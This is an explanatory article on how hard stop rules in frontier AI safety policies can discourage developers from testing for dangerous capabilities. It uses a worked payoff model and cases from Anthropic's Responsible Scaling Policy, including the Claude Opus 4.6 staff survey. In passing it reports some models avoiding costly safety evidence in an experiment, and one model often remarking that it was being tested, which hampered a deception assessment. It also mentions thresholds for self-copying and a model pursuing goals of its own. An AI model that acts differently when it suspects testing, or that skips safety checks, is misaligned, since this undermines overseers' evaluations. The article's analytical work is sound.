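# Perverse incentives created by hard stop conditions on AI training and deployment

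## What a hard stop condition is, and how it differs from a conditional one

A hard stop condition is a rule that ends the training or deployment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system once a stated event, called the trigger, occurs, even if the developer adds safeguards. Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and deployment is the use of that model by the public or by the developer's own staff. Most stop rules for AI are conditional, which means that work may continue past the trigger if the developer has stated safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as filtering out misuse, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

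The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company framework of this sort, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research group GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. In September 2025 two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, used the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to ask governments for something much firmer, international prohibitions that no precaution would lift.

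### What a stop rule is made of

A stop rule has five parts: its trigger, the party that measures the trigger, the activity that must stop, the people it binds, and the way it can end or change.

The trigger can be a test result, an official judgement, or an amount of compute, the computing power used in training. A trigger defined by what a model can do is a capability threshold. In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) set one such threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that test whether a model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. An outsider with access to the model could check whether it had reached that rate. The 2026 policy has a threshold for automated research, which a model crosses when Anthropic determines that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. That is a hard judgement to make. Anthropic reworded the threshold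 in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Developers usually do their own measuring. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders at OpenAI reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest instead an impartial international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use the same auditing methods for every company and country.

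Stop conditions vary widely in how much they halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but lets development continue. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the response depended on the situation. If the company learned that its testers had missed a dangerous ability in a model already on sale, it would halt deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If a model passed the next safety level during training, staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

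A company policy binds the company and at most its business partners. For example, Anthropic promised in 2023 to write the same or similar safety measures into its distributors' contracts. A law binds everyone in its territory, and a treaty binds the states that join. A stop is unilateral when one developer or country halts while its rivals continue. Displacement occurs when restricted work moves to developers or countries that the rule does not bind.

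A developer that starts a halt may also decide when it ends. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A developer can also rewrite the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was doing so in August 2026, just as its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in its framework.

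Some policies also contain an escape clause, which lets a developer loosen its own rule, usually because rivals have not adopted it. Anthropic's was introduced in 2023 for emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund point out that the second version of the policy widened the clause to apply whenever any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

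### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A developer that relies on capability thresholds needs a way to tell when a model has reached one. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cross a threshold, such as building working attacks on well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testers often begin with a simple test. Anthropic's 2023 protocol, for example, allowed for a multiple-choice test first, with slower and harder tests only for models that did well on it. The company promised to run its evaluations at least every three months, and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power.

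A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic built a safety buffer into its evaluations. A model that just failed to trigger them should still have been about a sixfold scale-up away from real danger. A year later the company replaced the sixfold figure with rough estimates, explaining in its policy's changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set such a precise margin.

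The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. They might reword the questions, give the model tools, let it try many times and keep the best answer, or train it a little further on the task. Weak elicitation gives low scores. For example, a model trained to refuse to discuss toxins can fail a chemistry test that it has the knowledge to pass.

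For this reason, Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model covered anything the model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its training budget. The company's testing sometimes fell short of this standard. In an October 2024 entry in its version history, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

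A rule-out is a developer's finding that a model has not reached a threshold. It is much harder to establish than the opposite, because one successful break-in proves that a model can break in, while a hundred failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and by early 2026 this had become a practical problem. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

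If a rule requires evidence of danger before work must stop, an unclear test result lets work continue, but if the developer must first rule the danger out, the same result stops it. An international group of scientists favoured the stricter rule in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross a line. OpenAI also acted on an unclear result in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra.

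A developer that cannot rule out a capability may still offer a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can rest on safeguards as well as on the model's limits.

### From outright bans to conditional pauses

Legal bans are at the unconditional end of the scale. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits outright any application in its "unacceptable risk" tier, such as social scoring. These bans cover particular uses of AI and do not require a company to stop training a model because it has become too capable.

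The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Suggested examples include keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and forbidding the development of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

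Several of the examples have conditions built in. The line on cyberweapons covers only their "uncontrolled release", and the line on self-copying systems does not rule out authorised ones. The organisers do not endorse any particular example and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats.

Governments have been slow to accept the offer. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump dismissed any international plan for controlling AI as a "globalist scheme" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). On that schedule, even a general framework would come well after the campaign's deadline.

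Company pledges are more conditional. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", an exception that makes the limit conditional. Anthropic's 2023 policy was also conditional, because it required a pause only until safeguards caught up.

So frontier AI offers few unconditional lines to study, but it does have conditional rules that act as hard stops for as long as nobody can build adequate safeguards. Anthropic warned in 2023 that its higher safety levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs" to produce affirmative evidence of safety. In 2026 it cited a report by the think tank RAND that describes the top standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". OpenAI's framework, in the passage quoted by the organisers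 of the Global Call, has the company "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Most of the evidence on hard stops comes from cases like these. It applies to true hard stops with one reservation. A developer under a conditional rule can still hope to resume by judging its safeguards good enough, and a true hard stop removes that option.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

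Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and matched each level with required protections. The company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. If a model triggered a test and the protections against theft and escape were ready, the company could switch them on and continue. If they were not, it had to pause training and investigate. It could resume after showing that the test had been too cautious and writing a better one, or after defining the next level and putting its protections in place.

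Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written the same year, it called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

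Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contains that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace.

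Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments". One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company met this goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. If it had missed the deadline, it would not have had to stop training or deploying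 models. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other circumstances, and its policy has stated this explicitly since April 2026.

People disagree about how much the rewrite gave up. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they argue that the escape clause had always made the old commitment conditional. They fault Anthropic for not correcting the many readers who had taken the commitment as binding.

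### The objections to hard stops

Critics raise three objections to hard stops. A developer that must halt when a test comes out positive has a reason to test weakly or keep quiet about the results. Work that a rule forbids can move to companies or countries the rule does not cover. Anyone who stops alone gives up the lead to rivals who may be less careful.

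## Why a developer may prefer not to test: a worked model

A stop rule works only if someone tests for the condition that triggers it, and under company frameworks the developer usually does the testing. A short calculation shows when a developer is better off not testing.

### When testing pays

Suppose a company has trained an AI model and expects to earn V from releasing it. With probability p, the model has a dangerous capability that triggers the rule. If the company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, it loses L through lawsuits, fines and departing customers. A test costs c, and we assume for now that it is always accurate.

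A company that skips the test has no finding that would trigger the rule, so it releases the model. It earns V and loses L with probability p, for an average payoff of V − pL.

A company that tests pays c whatever the result. If the result is negative, it releases the model and earns V. A positive result reduces its payoff by m. Under a conditional regime, the company can abandon the model and lose V, or pay S for adequate safeguards and continue. It will choose the cheaper option, so m is the smaller of V and S. Under a hard stop, it can't continue even with safeguards, so m is V. If a positive result has probability p, the company's expected payoff from testing is V − pm − c.

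The company tests if V − pm − c is at least as large as V − pL. V cancels, which leaves this condition:

p(L − m) ≥ c

The left side is what the company expects to save by finding the danger before release. The test saves nothing if the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, the test replaces a loss of L with a loss of m. When L is smaller than m the saving is negative, and the company would turn down a free test. (All this assumes that V is larger than pL, so that an untested release is worth making.)

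As an invented example, let V be 1,000, p be 0.2, L be 600 and c be 10. An untested release has expected earnings of 880, which is 1,000 less an expected loss of 120. Under a hard stop, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × (600 − 1,000), or −80, so the company does not test. Testing would lower its expected earnings to 790.

If the rule lets the company continue after adding safeguards that cost 150, the left side becomes 0.2 × (600 − 150), or 90, which is well above the price of the test, so the company tests. But if adequate safeguards cost 700, the left side is −20, and the company again prefers not to test.

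| Rule | Cost of a positive result (m) | p(L − m) | Expected result if it tests | Expected result if it does not | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 1,000 | −80 | 790 | 880 | No test |
| Conditional, safeguards cost 150 | 150 | 90 | 960 | 880 | Test |
| Conditional, safeguards cost 700 | 700 | −20 | 850 | 880 | No test |
| Conditional, safeguards cost 1,000 or more | 1,000 | −80 | 790 | 880 | No test |

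The break-even cost of safeguards here is 550. Once S reaches V, the company would rather abandon the model than protect it, and the conditional rule creates the same incentive as the hard stop. So a promise that work may resume once safeguards are in place encourages testing only if the company thinks it can afford the safeguards. If nobody knows how to build them, S is effectively unlimited.

The claim that hard stops backfire also requires a comparison with having no rule. A company with no rule can respond to a positive result by releasing the model anyway and accepting L, so it loses nothing by testing except the price of the test. If safeguards cost 150, such a company would test voluntarily and fix whatever it found. Under a hard stop, the same company releases the model untested, which raises the chance that a dangerous model reaches the public without safeguards from zero to 20%.

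If safeguards cost 700, however, the unregulated company would not test either, because even after a positive result its cheapest option would be to release the model. The hard stop therefore discourages testing only where safeguards are cheap enough that the developer would have tested without it.

Even there, a company could put safeguards on every model without testing any of them. In the example, this would avoid an expected loss of 120, so it is worth doing when safeguards cost less than that.

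Either of two changes would make the company test even under a hard stop. The first is a much larger L, since the left side reaches 10 only when L reaches 1,050. The second is a rule that bars release by default until the developer has ruled out the danger, whereas the calculation so far lets a company release an untested model. Under that rule, skipping the test earns nothing and testing earns 790 on average.

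### Penalties and weak tests

A regulator could instead fine the company an amount F for skipping the test. Under the hard stop the company is 90 better off without the test, so F must be at least 90. With safeguards at 700, a fine of 30 would be enough.

But a company that has to test still has some choice about how well it does so. Let q be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a dangerous capability that the model really has. Weak elicitation lowers q. The company now finds the danger with probability pq and misses it with probability p(1 − q). Compared with an untested release, its gain from testing is:

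pq(L − m) − c

When L is larger than m, the company wants the best test it can get. With safeguards at 150, it gains 9 from every extra ten percentage points of sensitivity. Under the hard stop, L is smaller than m and the company loses 8 for every extra ten points, so it will pick the weakest test that the rules accept. Raising the fine F does not change this, because the company avoids the fine by running any test that counts.

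For example, if the rules accept a test with a sensitivity of 10%, the company expects 862 from using it, compared with 790 from a perfect test. A clean result from the weak test lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 18.4%, yet the company can truthfully report that it tested the model and found no danger.

A regulator can respond by setting a high minimum for q, but if its powers are limited, it can set the minimum too high. If the law caps the fine at 50, the company will accept a test only if 10 + 80q is no more than 50, so the sensitivity can be at most 50%. If the regulator insists on 90%, the company pays the fine instead of testing, and nobody learns anything. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) similarly finds that when sellers can have their goods certified, a regulator who wants the market to be as well informed as possible prefers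 a less precise test, because more sellers then take it.

Setting the bar very low can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. In this game, a weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can leave the finished product less safe than no minimum at all.

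Companies can also exploit the way a regulator scores a test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies regulators who can judge an AI service only by its outputs. If a rule requires a score above 60 on each of two tasks, a model that scores 40 and 90 fails, and so does one that scores 90 and 40. But a provider that sends half its queries to each model averages 65 on both tasks and passes, without having improved either model. The paper proves that a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any mixture of failing services also fails. Checklists of separate requirements usually do not meet that condition.

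### The developer's loss and society's

L counts only the developer's losses. To evaluate the same decision for society, replace L with H, the harm to everyone, and set H to 3,000. (This treats V as the model's whole benefit, which leaves out anything customers gain beyond the price they pay.) Under the hard stop, the left side becomes 0.2 × (3,000 − 1,000), or 400. After subtracting the cost of the test, society gains 390 from a perfect test, while the company loses 90.

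Society and the company also disagree about how good the test should be. A test with 10% sensitivity is worth only 30 to society, but the company much prefers it to a perfect one. Once H exceeds 5,000, society would rather the company shelve the model than release it untested.

We can expect L to fall well short of H for several reasons, the most basic being that a company cannot pay more than it has. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the example of a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the other five trillion. If the developer must pay for any harm regardless of how careful it was, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial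 Intelligence* that a negligence rule, under which a careful company may escape liability, does somewhat better. In this section's worked example, L would have to reach 1,050 before liability alone made the company test under a hard stop, which is more than a company with little besides the new model could lose.

Competition widens the gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of catastrophe. Each gains by arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative calibration with three laboratories, the takeoff period, when AI progress accelerates sharply, lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much of their effort goes to research.

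The closest formal work on a developer's decision to test is *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2026). In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or try it first on a limited group of users, which they call beta testing. The developer tests first only if its own expected share of the outside harm exceeds the price it can charge per user, whereas society would count the harm to every household. In a country of 100 million households, if the developer suffers as much as one household does, society would want testing to begin at a level of risk roughly 100 million times lower than the developer would.

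In that model, no stop rule operates before the regulator steps in, and a bad result does not threaten the developer. More information always raises its expected future profit. The developer still tests too little because it values immediate sales more than avoiding harm that falls mostly on other people. Removing a hard stop would therefore not by itself produce as much testing as society wants.

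The usual economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm, which would raise L to H. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and carries on. The regulator could adjust the tax for optimism, but it cannot see what developers believe, and developers would gain by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a mandatory trial, after which the regulator decides on wider release. An earlier version of their paper found that mandatory testing was not enough by itself, but that adding liability for harm came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

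In the worked example with safeguards at 150, a company that puts the probability of danger at 2% instead of 20% no longer tests, because the left side falls from 90 to 9. Under a hard stop, the same optimism makes the company easier to persuade to test. Because it thinks a positive result is unlikely, a fine of 18 is enough, while a company that puts the probability at 20% would need a fine of 90.

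### The economics of not knowing

Economists studied this problem for ordinary products long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) consider firms that can pay to find out how much harm their products cause. If firms must publish whatever they find, fewer of them look. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good news and withhold bad news, which makes finding out more valuable. Buyers are suspicious of silent firms, but they cannot tell which ones found bad news and which never looked.

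The effect can be large. Suppose a firm's profit is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm per unit and is equally likely to be 0 or 4. This is a case of the straight-line demand that Polinsky and Shavell analyse. If the firm does not test, buyers assume an average harm of 2 and the profit is 16. If it tests and must publish the result, its profit is 25 or 9, an average of 17. The information is therefore worth 1 to the firm, but it is worth 2 to society, because with straight-line demand and compulsory disclosure the firm's gain is always half of society's. If the test costs 1.5, the firm will not buy it, though society would benefit.

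Now suppose that firms may keep their test results private and that 40% of them test. The average harm among silent firms is then 2.5, and a silent firm earns about 14.1. A test gives it an even chance of raising its earnings from 14.1 to 25, so the information is worth about 5.5, more than five times its value under compulsory disclosure.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers all the information firms have, but firms gather more when disclosure is voluntary. The choice makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product does however careful it was, because buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk.

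The result also depends on what the test costs. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) had already examined free tests. When a test is free and disclosure is optional, buyers see no innocent reason for silence and assume the worst, which pushes firms with good products to test and publish. If the law requires firms to disclose any results they have, a silent firm can plausibly say it never tested, and buyers have less reason to think its product is bad.

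A hard stop discourages testing more than compulsory disclosure does. In the example above, a firm that had to publish its results still gained 1 from testing, because good news brought in customers. In the AI example, the company gains nothing from a clean result and loses the whole model after a positive one, so the value of knowing the result is negative.

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out what a firm knows, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Without such powers, a company under a stop rule could run the test and hide the result. Regulators can also order tests directly, but then they have to specify them. For example, US rules require mattress makers to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic.

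Liability law can discourage testing even without a stop rule. Ramakrishnan argues that a company's own test records can help injured people show that its product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can bring punitive damages on top of compensation. In the worked example, suppose there is no stop rule, safeguards cost 700, and releasing a model known to be dangerous raises L from 600 to 900. The company's cheapest response to a positive result is then to add the safeguards. The left side is again −20, so the company again does not test.

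Ramakrishnan notes that a company can also use its testing as proof that it took reasonable care. When the parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI over its GPT-4o model, the company stressed in its answer to the complaint that it had tested the model thoroughly before release.

Such a defence makes testing more attractive, but it may reward weak tests. Suppose that a company with a record of testing loses 450 from a missed danger instead of 600. Under the hard stop, the test with 10% sensitivity now leaves the company with 889, slightly more than the 880 from not testing, while a perfect test still leaves it with 790. The defence encourages good testing only if courts look closely at how the company tested.

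Most of this is theory, and there is little evidence on how people or firms respond to such incentives in AI. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) instead tested four AI models, giving them the chance to inspect safety evidence before they acted. All four always looked when doing so took no points and carried no obligation. When they had to give up 60 points to look, the rates fell to between 18% and 72%, depending on the model.

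A clause that threatened the payoff from deployment was the main deterrent for the models. A duty to fix any problem that the evidence revealed deterred them much less. This fits the worked example, in which a developer would accept paying S but not losing V. Under costly retrieval, the duty even raised the rate for two of the models, in one case from 33% to about 50%. But AI models are a poor stand-in for companies with shareholders, so the experiment is at best weak evidence of how a laboratory would behave.

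### What the calculation leaves out

In the worked example, a clean result gives the company only permission to carry on. In practice it might also win over customers, insurers or governments. If a clean result brought in an extra amount G, the company would collect it 80% of the time, and would choose to test under the hard stop once G reached 112.5, about 11% of the model's value. But this works only if outsiders can tell a good test from a poor one, because otherwise a 10% test would bring the same benefit.

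Developers also test models because they need to know what a model can do in order to improve and sell it. A company that sells a coding assistant will want to know how well it finds bugs, which is closely related to how well it can hack. If the results were worth 90 to the engineers, the company would test even under a hard stop. It might still avoid the specific test that the rule names, leaving its staff with a fair idea of the answer but no formal result.

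Employees who would leak a positive result make it hard to conceal, which gives the company more reason not to test. But they can also reveal that it skipped the test or ran a weak one, and the risk of exposure works like a larger F. They may also refuse to release a model they have not checked. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to treat frontier AI companies as purely self-interested, but he sees no reason to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

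The example covers a single release, but real developers deal with the same regulators many times. If skipping one test brought closer scrutiny that cost the company 30 on each of its next three models, it would lose 90 in total, the same amount the fine had to reach. Repeated dealings can also discourage honesty, because a company that reports a positive result today may expect the regulator to test its next model harder than its rivals' models. That expectation adds to the cost of getting a positive result.

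## What AI developers have done when a test could stop them

The worked example implies that a developer will avoid a positive test result when it cannot practically do what the rule then requires. The best first-hand account of that situation comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 policy revision.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

In 2023 Karnofsky worked on the idea of company scaling policies with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and spent about a year arguing for the change the company made in February 2026. He was worried about two thresholds, one for help with biological and chemical weapons and one for a dramatic speed-up of AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach them within two years. Staff generally understood the old policy to call for protection against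 state-backed thieves once models reached those thresholds, and Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years.

Declaring either threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 review for the watchdog group the Midas Project. He felt similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

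Karnofsky had a motive to stress the pressure, since it was one of his reasons for supporting the new policy. But a company that relies on its reputation for safety gains little when a senior employee says this about its risk assessments, which makes the admission more believable. His assurance that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because he worked on the policy and was partly judging his own colleagues. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited the same incentive in its case for the rewrite.

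He thinks the rule made staff work harder on defences against jailbreaks at the lower safety level, where they could build the required defences. In his account, as in the worked example, the distortion came when nobody knew how to meet the requirement.

One man's account of the pressure he felt is weak evidence of what companies did. A developer facing a test that could stop it might skip the test, run a weak one, interpret an unclear result as a pass, or report the result late or not at all. The record for 2025 and 2026 has some evidence on each.

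### Skipped tests

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the institute found no mention of any test for hacking or for help with biological or chemical weapons. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave no details of its safety evaluations. It published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security holes in real software, but presented it as an ordinary benchmark result, not as part of a risk assessment.

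This is poor evidence that stop rules discourage testing, because none of these four companies has published a safety framework, so they had no trigger to avoid. All five companies that do have frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published at least some dangerous-capability evaluations. On this record, companies with rules test more, but the rules may not explain all of the difference, because companies that worry about catastrophe tend both to write rules and to run tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and they may have run tests that they never mentioned publicly.

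Companies with frameworks left gaps too. xAI published nothing on whether Grok 4.1 could do AI research. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the company's own staff had used the model widely, too late for their findings to prevent that use. But OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

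### Weak tests

In the worked example, a company facing a hard stop prefers the least sensitive test that the rules accept. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model in February 2026, includes measurements that help show how much room a company has to choose such a test. Several of them compare scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

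| Test | Model | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× (standard scaffold) | 427× (experimental scaffold) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.1% (low effort) | 65.4% (maximum effort) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 57.5% (general scaffold) | 64.7% (OpenAI's own scaffold) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% (standard prompt) | 81.4% (adjusted prompt) |

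The first row matters most for thresholds. Anthropic estimates that a 200× speed-up would take an expert about eight hours and a 300× speed-up about forty. The model's speed-up was just under 200× with the standard scaffold and well over 300× with the experimental one. The other differences are smaller, but ten points on Terminal-Bench would be enough to move a model across a fixed threshold.

More effort can lower a model's score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort. A careful tester therefore has to try several set-ups and keep the best result. Anthropic does some of this by testing several versions of each model, including some without the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests, and counting the highest score any version achieved.

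These figures measure how far a developer could push a score down. They are not evidence that anyone did so, and Anthropic chose to publish the 427× result, which made its own rule-out harder to defend. Outside critics still think developers do too little. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all underestimate their models in this way and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised xAI for weak elicitation.

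Developers do not always reach a convenient verdict when their elicitation is weak. Meta ran sensitive biology and chemistry tests on its model Muse Spark in an isolated computing cluster without external tools. It described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do and still concluded that it could not rule out the danger.

A developer can also weaken a test by allowing too little time for it. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not have enough time for a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), complained that three days is enough only for limited automated tests. Short deadlines do not show that a company feared the findings, because a company hurrying to release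 a product would set the same ones.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

The best-documented case of an unclear result is Anthropic's judgement on its AI R&D-4 research threshold, which the company defined as a model's ability to do the whole job of one of its entry-level, remote-only researchers.

Anthropic had automated tests meant to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored above the cutoff on most of them. It sped up a small language-model training program 34-fold, compared with 4-fold for an expert's solution. It scored 0.61 on a suite of research tasks, just above the 0.60 cutoff under which Anthropic felt confident that a model was not dangerous. It fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the harder checks and the cutoff was 90%. Anthropic concluded that the tests were no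 longer useful for ruling the threshold out and relied mainly on a survey of its staff.

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model, with three months of better scaffolding and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. The company then contacted the other five, some of whose answers to other questions seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

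Anthropic disclosed the original split, called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model", and expected that models in the near future could well cross the line. It had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as a crossing. It had also widened the sample beyond the heavy users who dominated earlier surveys, reasoning that their work might be unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people with less experience of a model are less able to judge it.

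Critics focused on the question and the follow-up. Mowshowitz argued that an employee who saw a 10% chance that the model qualified should count against ruling it out, yet the survey recorded that person as a no. He also wondered whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, said the process went against the spirit of the original policy, which he thought would probably have required a temporary stop. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down.

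METR, which had access to some unpublished material, examined the same survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so a unanimous result would have been compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide on the threshold, and in the key table Anthropic asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also learned that one of the five employees never directly answered the question in the follow-up. It suggested it would be more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

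METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and the lack of any credible account of the model automating a key field during months of public use. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its method could not have established it.

It is less clear that a stop rule led to the verdict. Crossing AI R&D-4 would not in itself have halted anything. It would have required security protections that Anthropic already had in place and a written case that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had promised a report to that standard for any model stronger than Opus 4.5, the previous model, so that compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgement, and it published the report by 10 February. The survey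 is better evidence of how loose a developer's judgement of its own model can be than of how fear of a pause affects that judgement.

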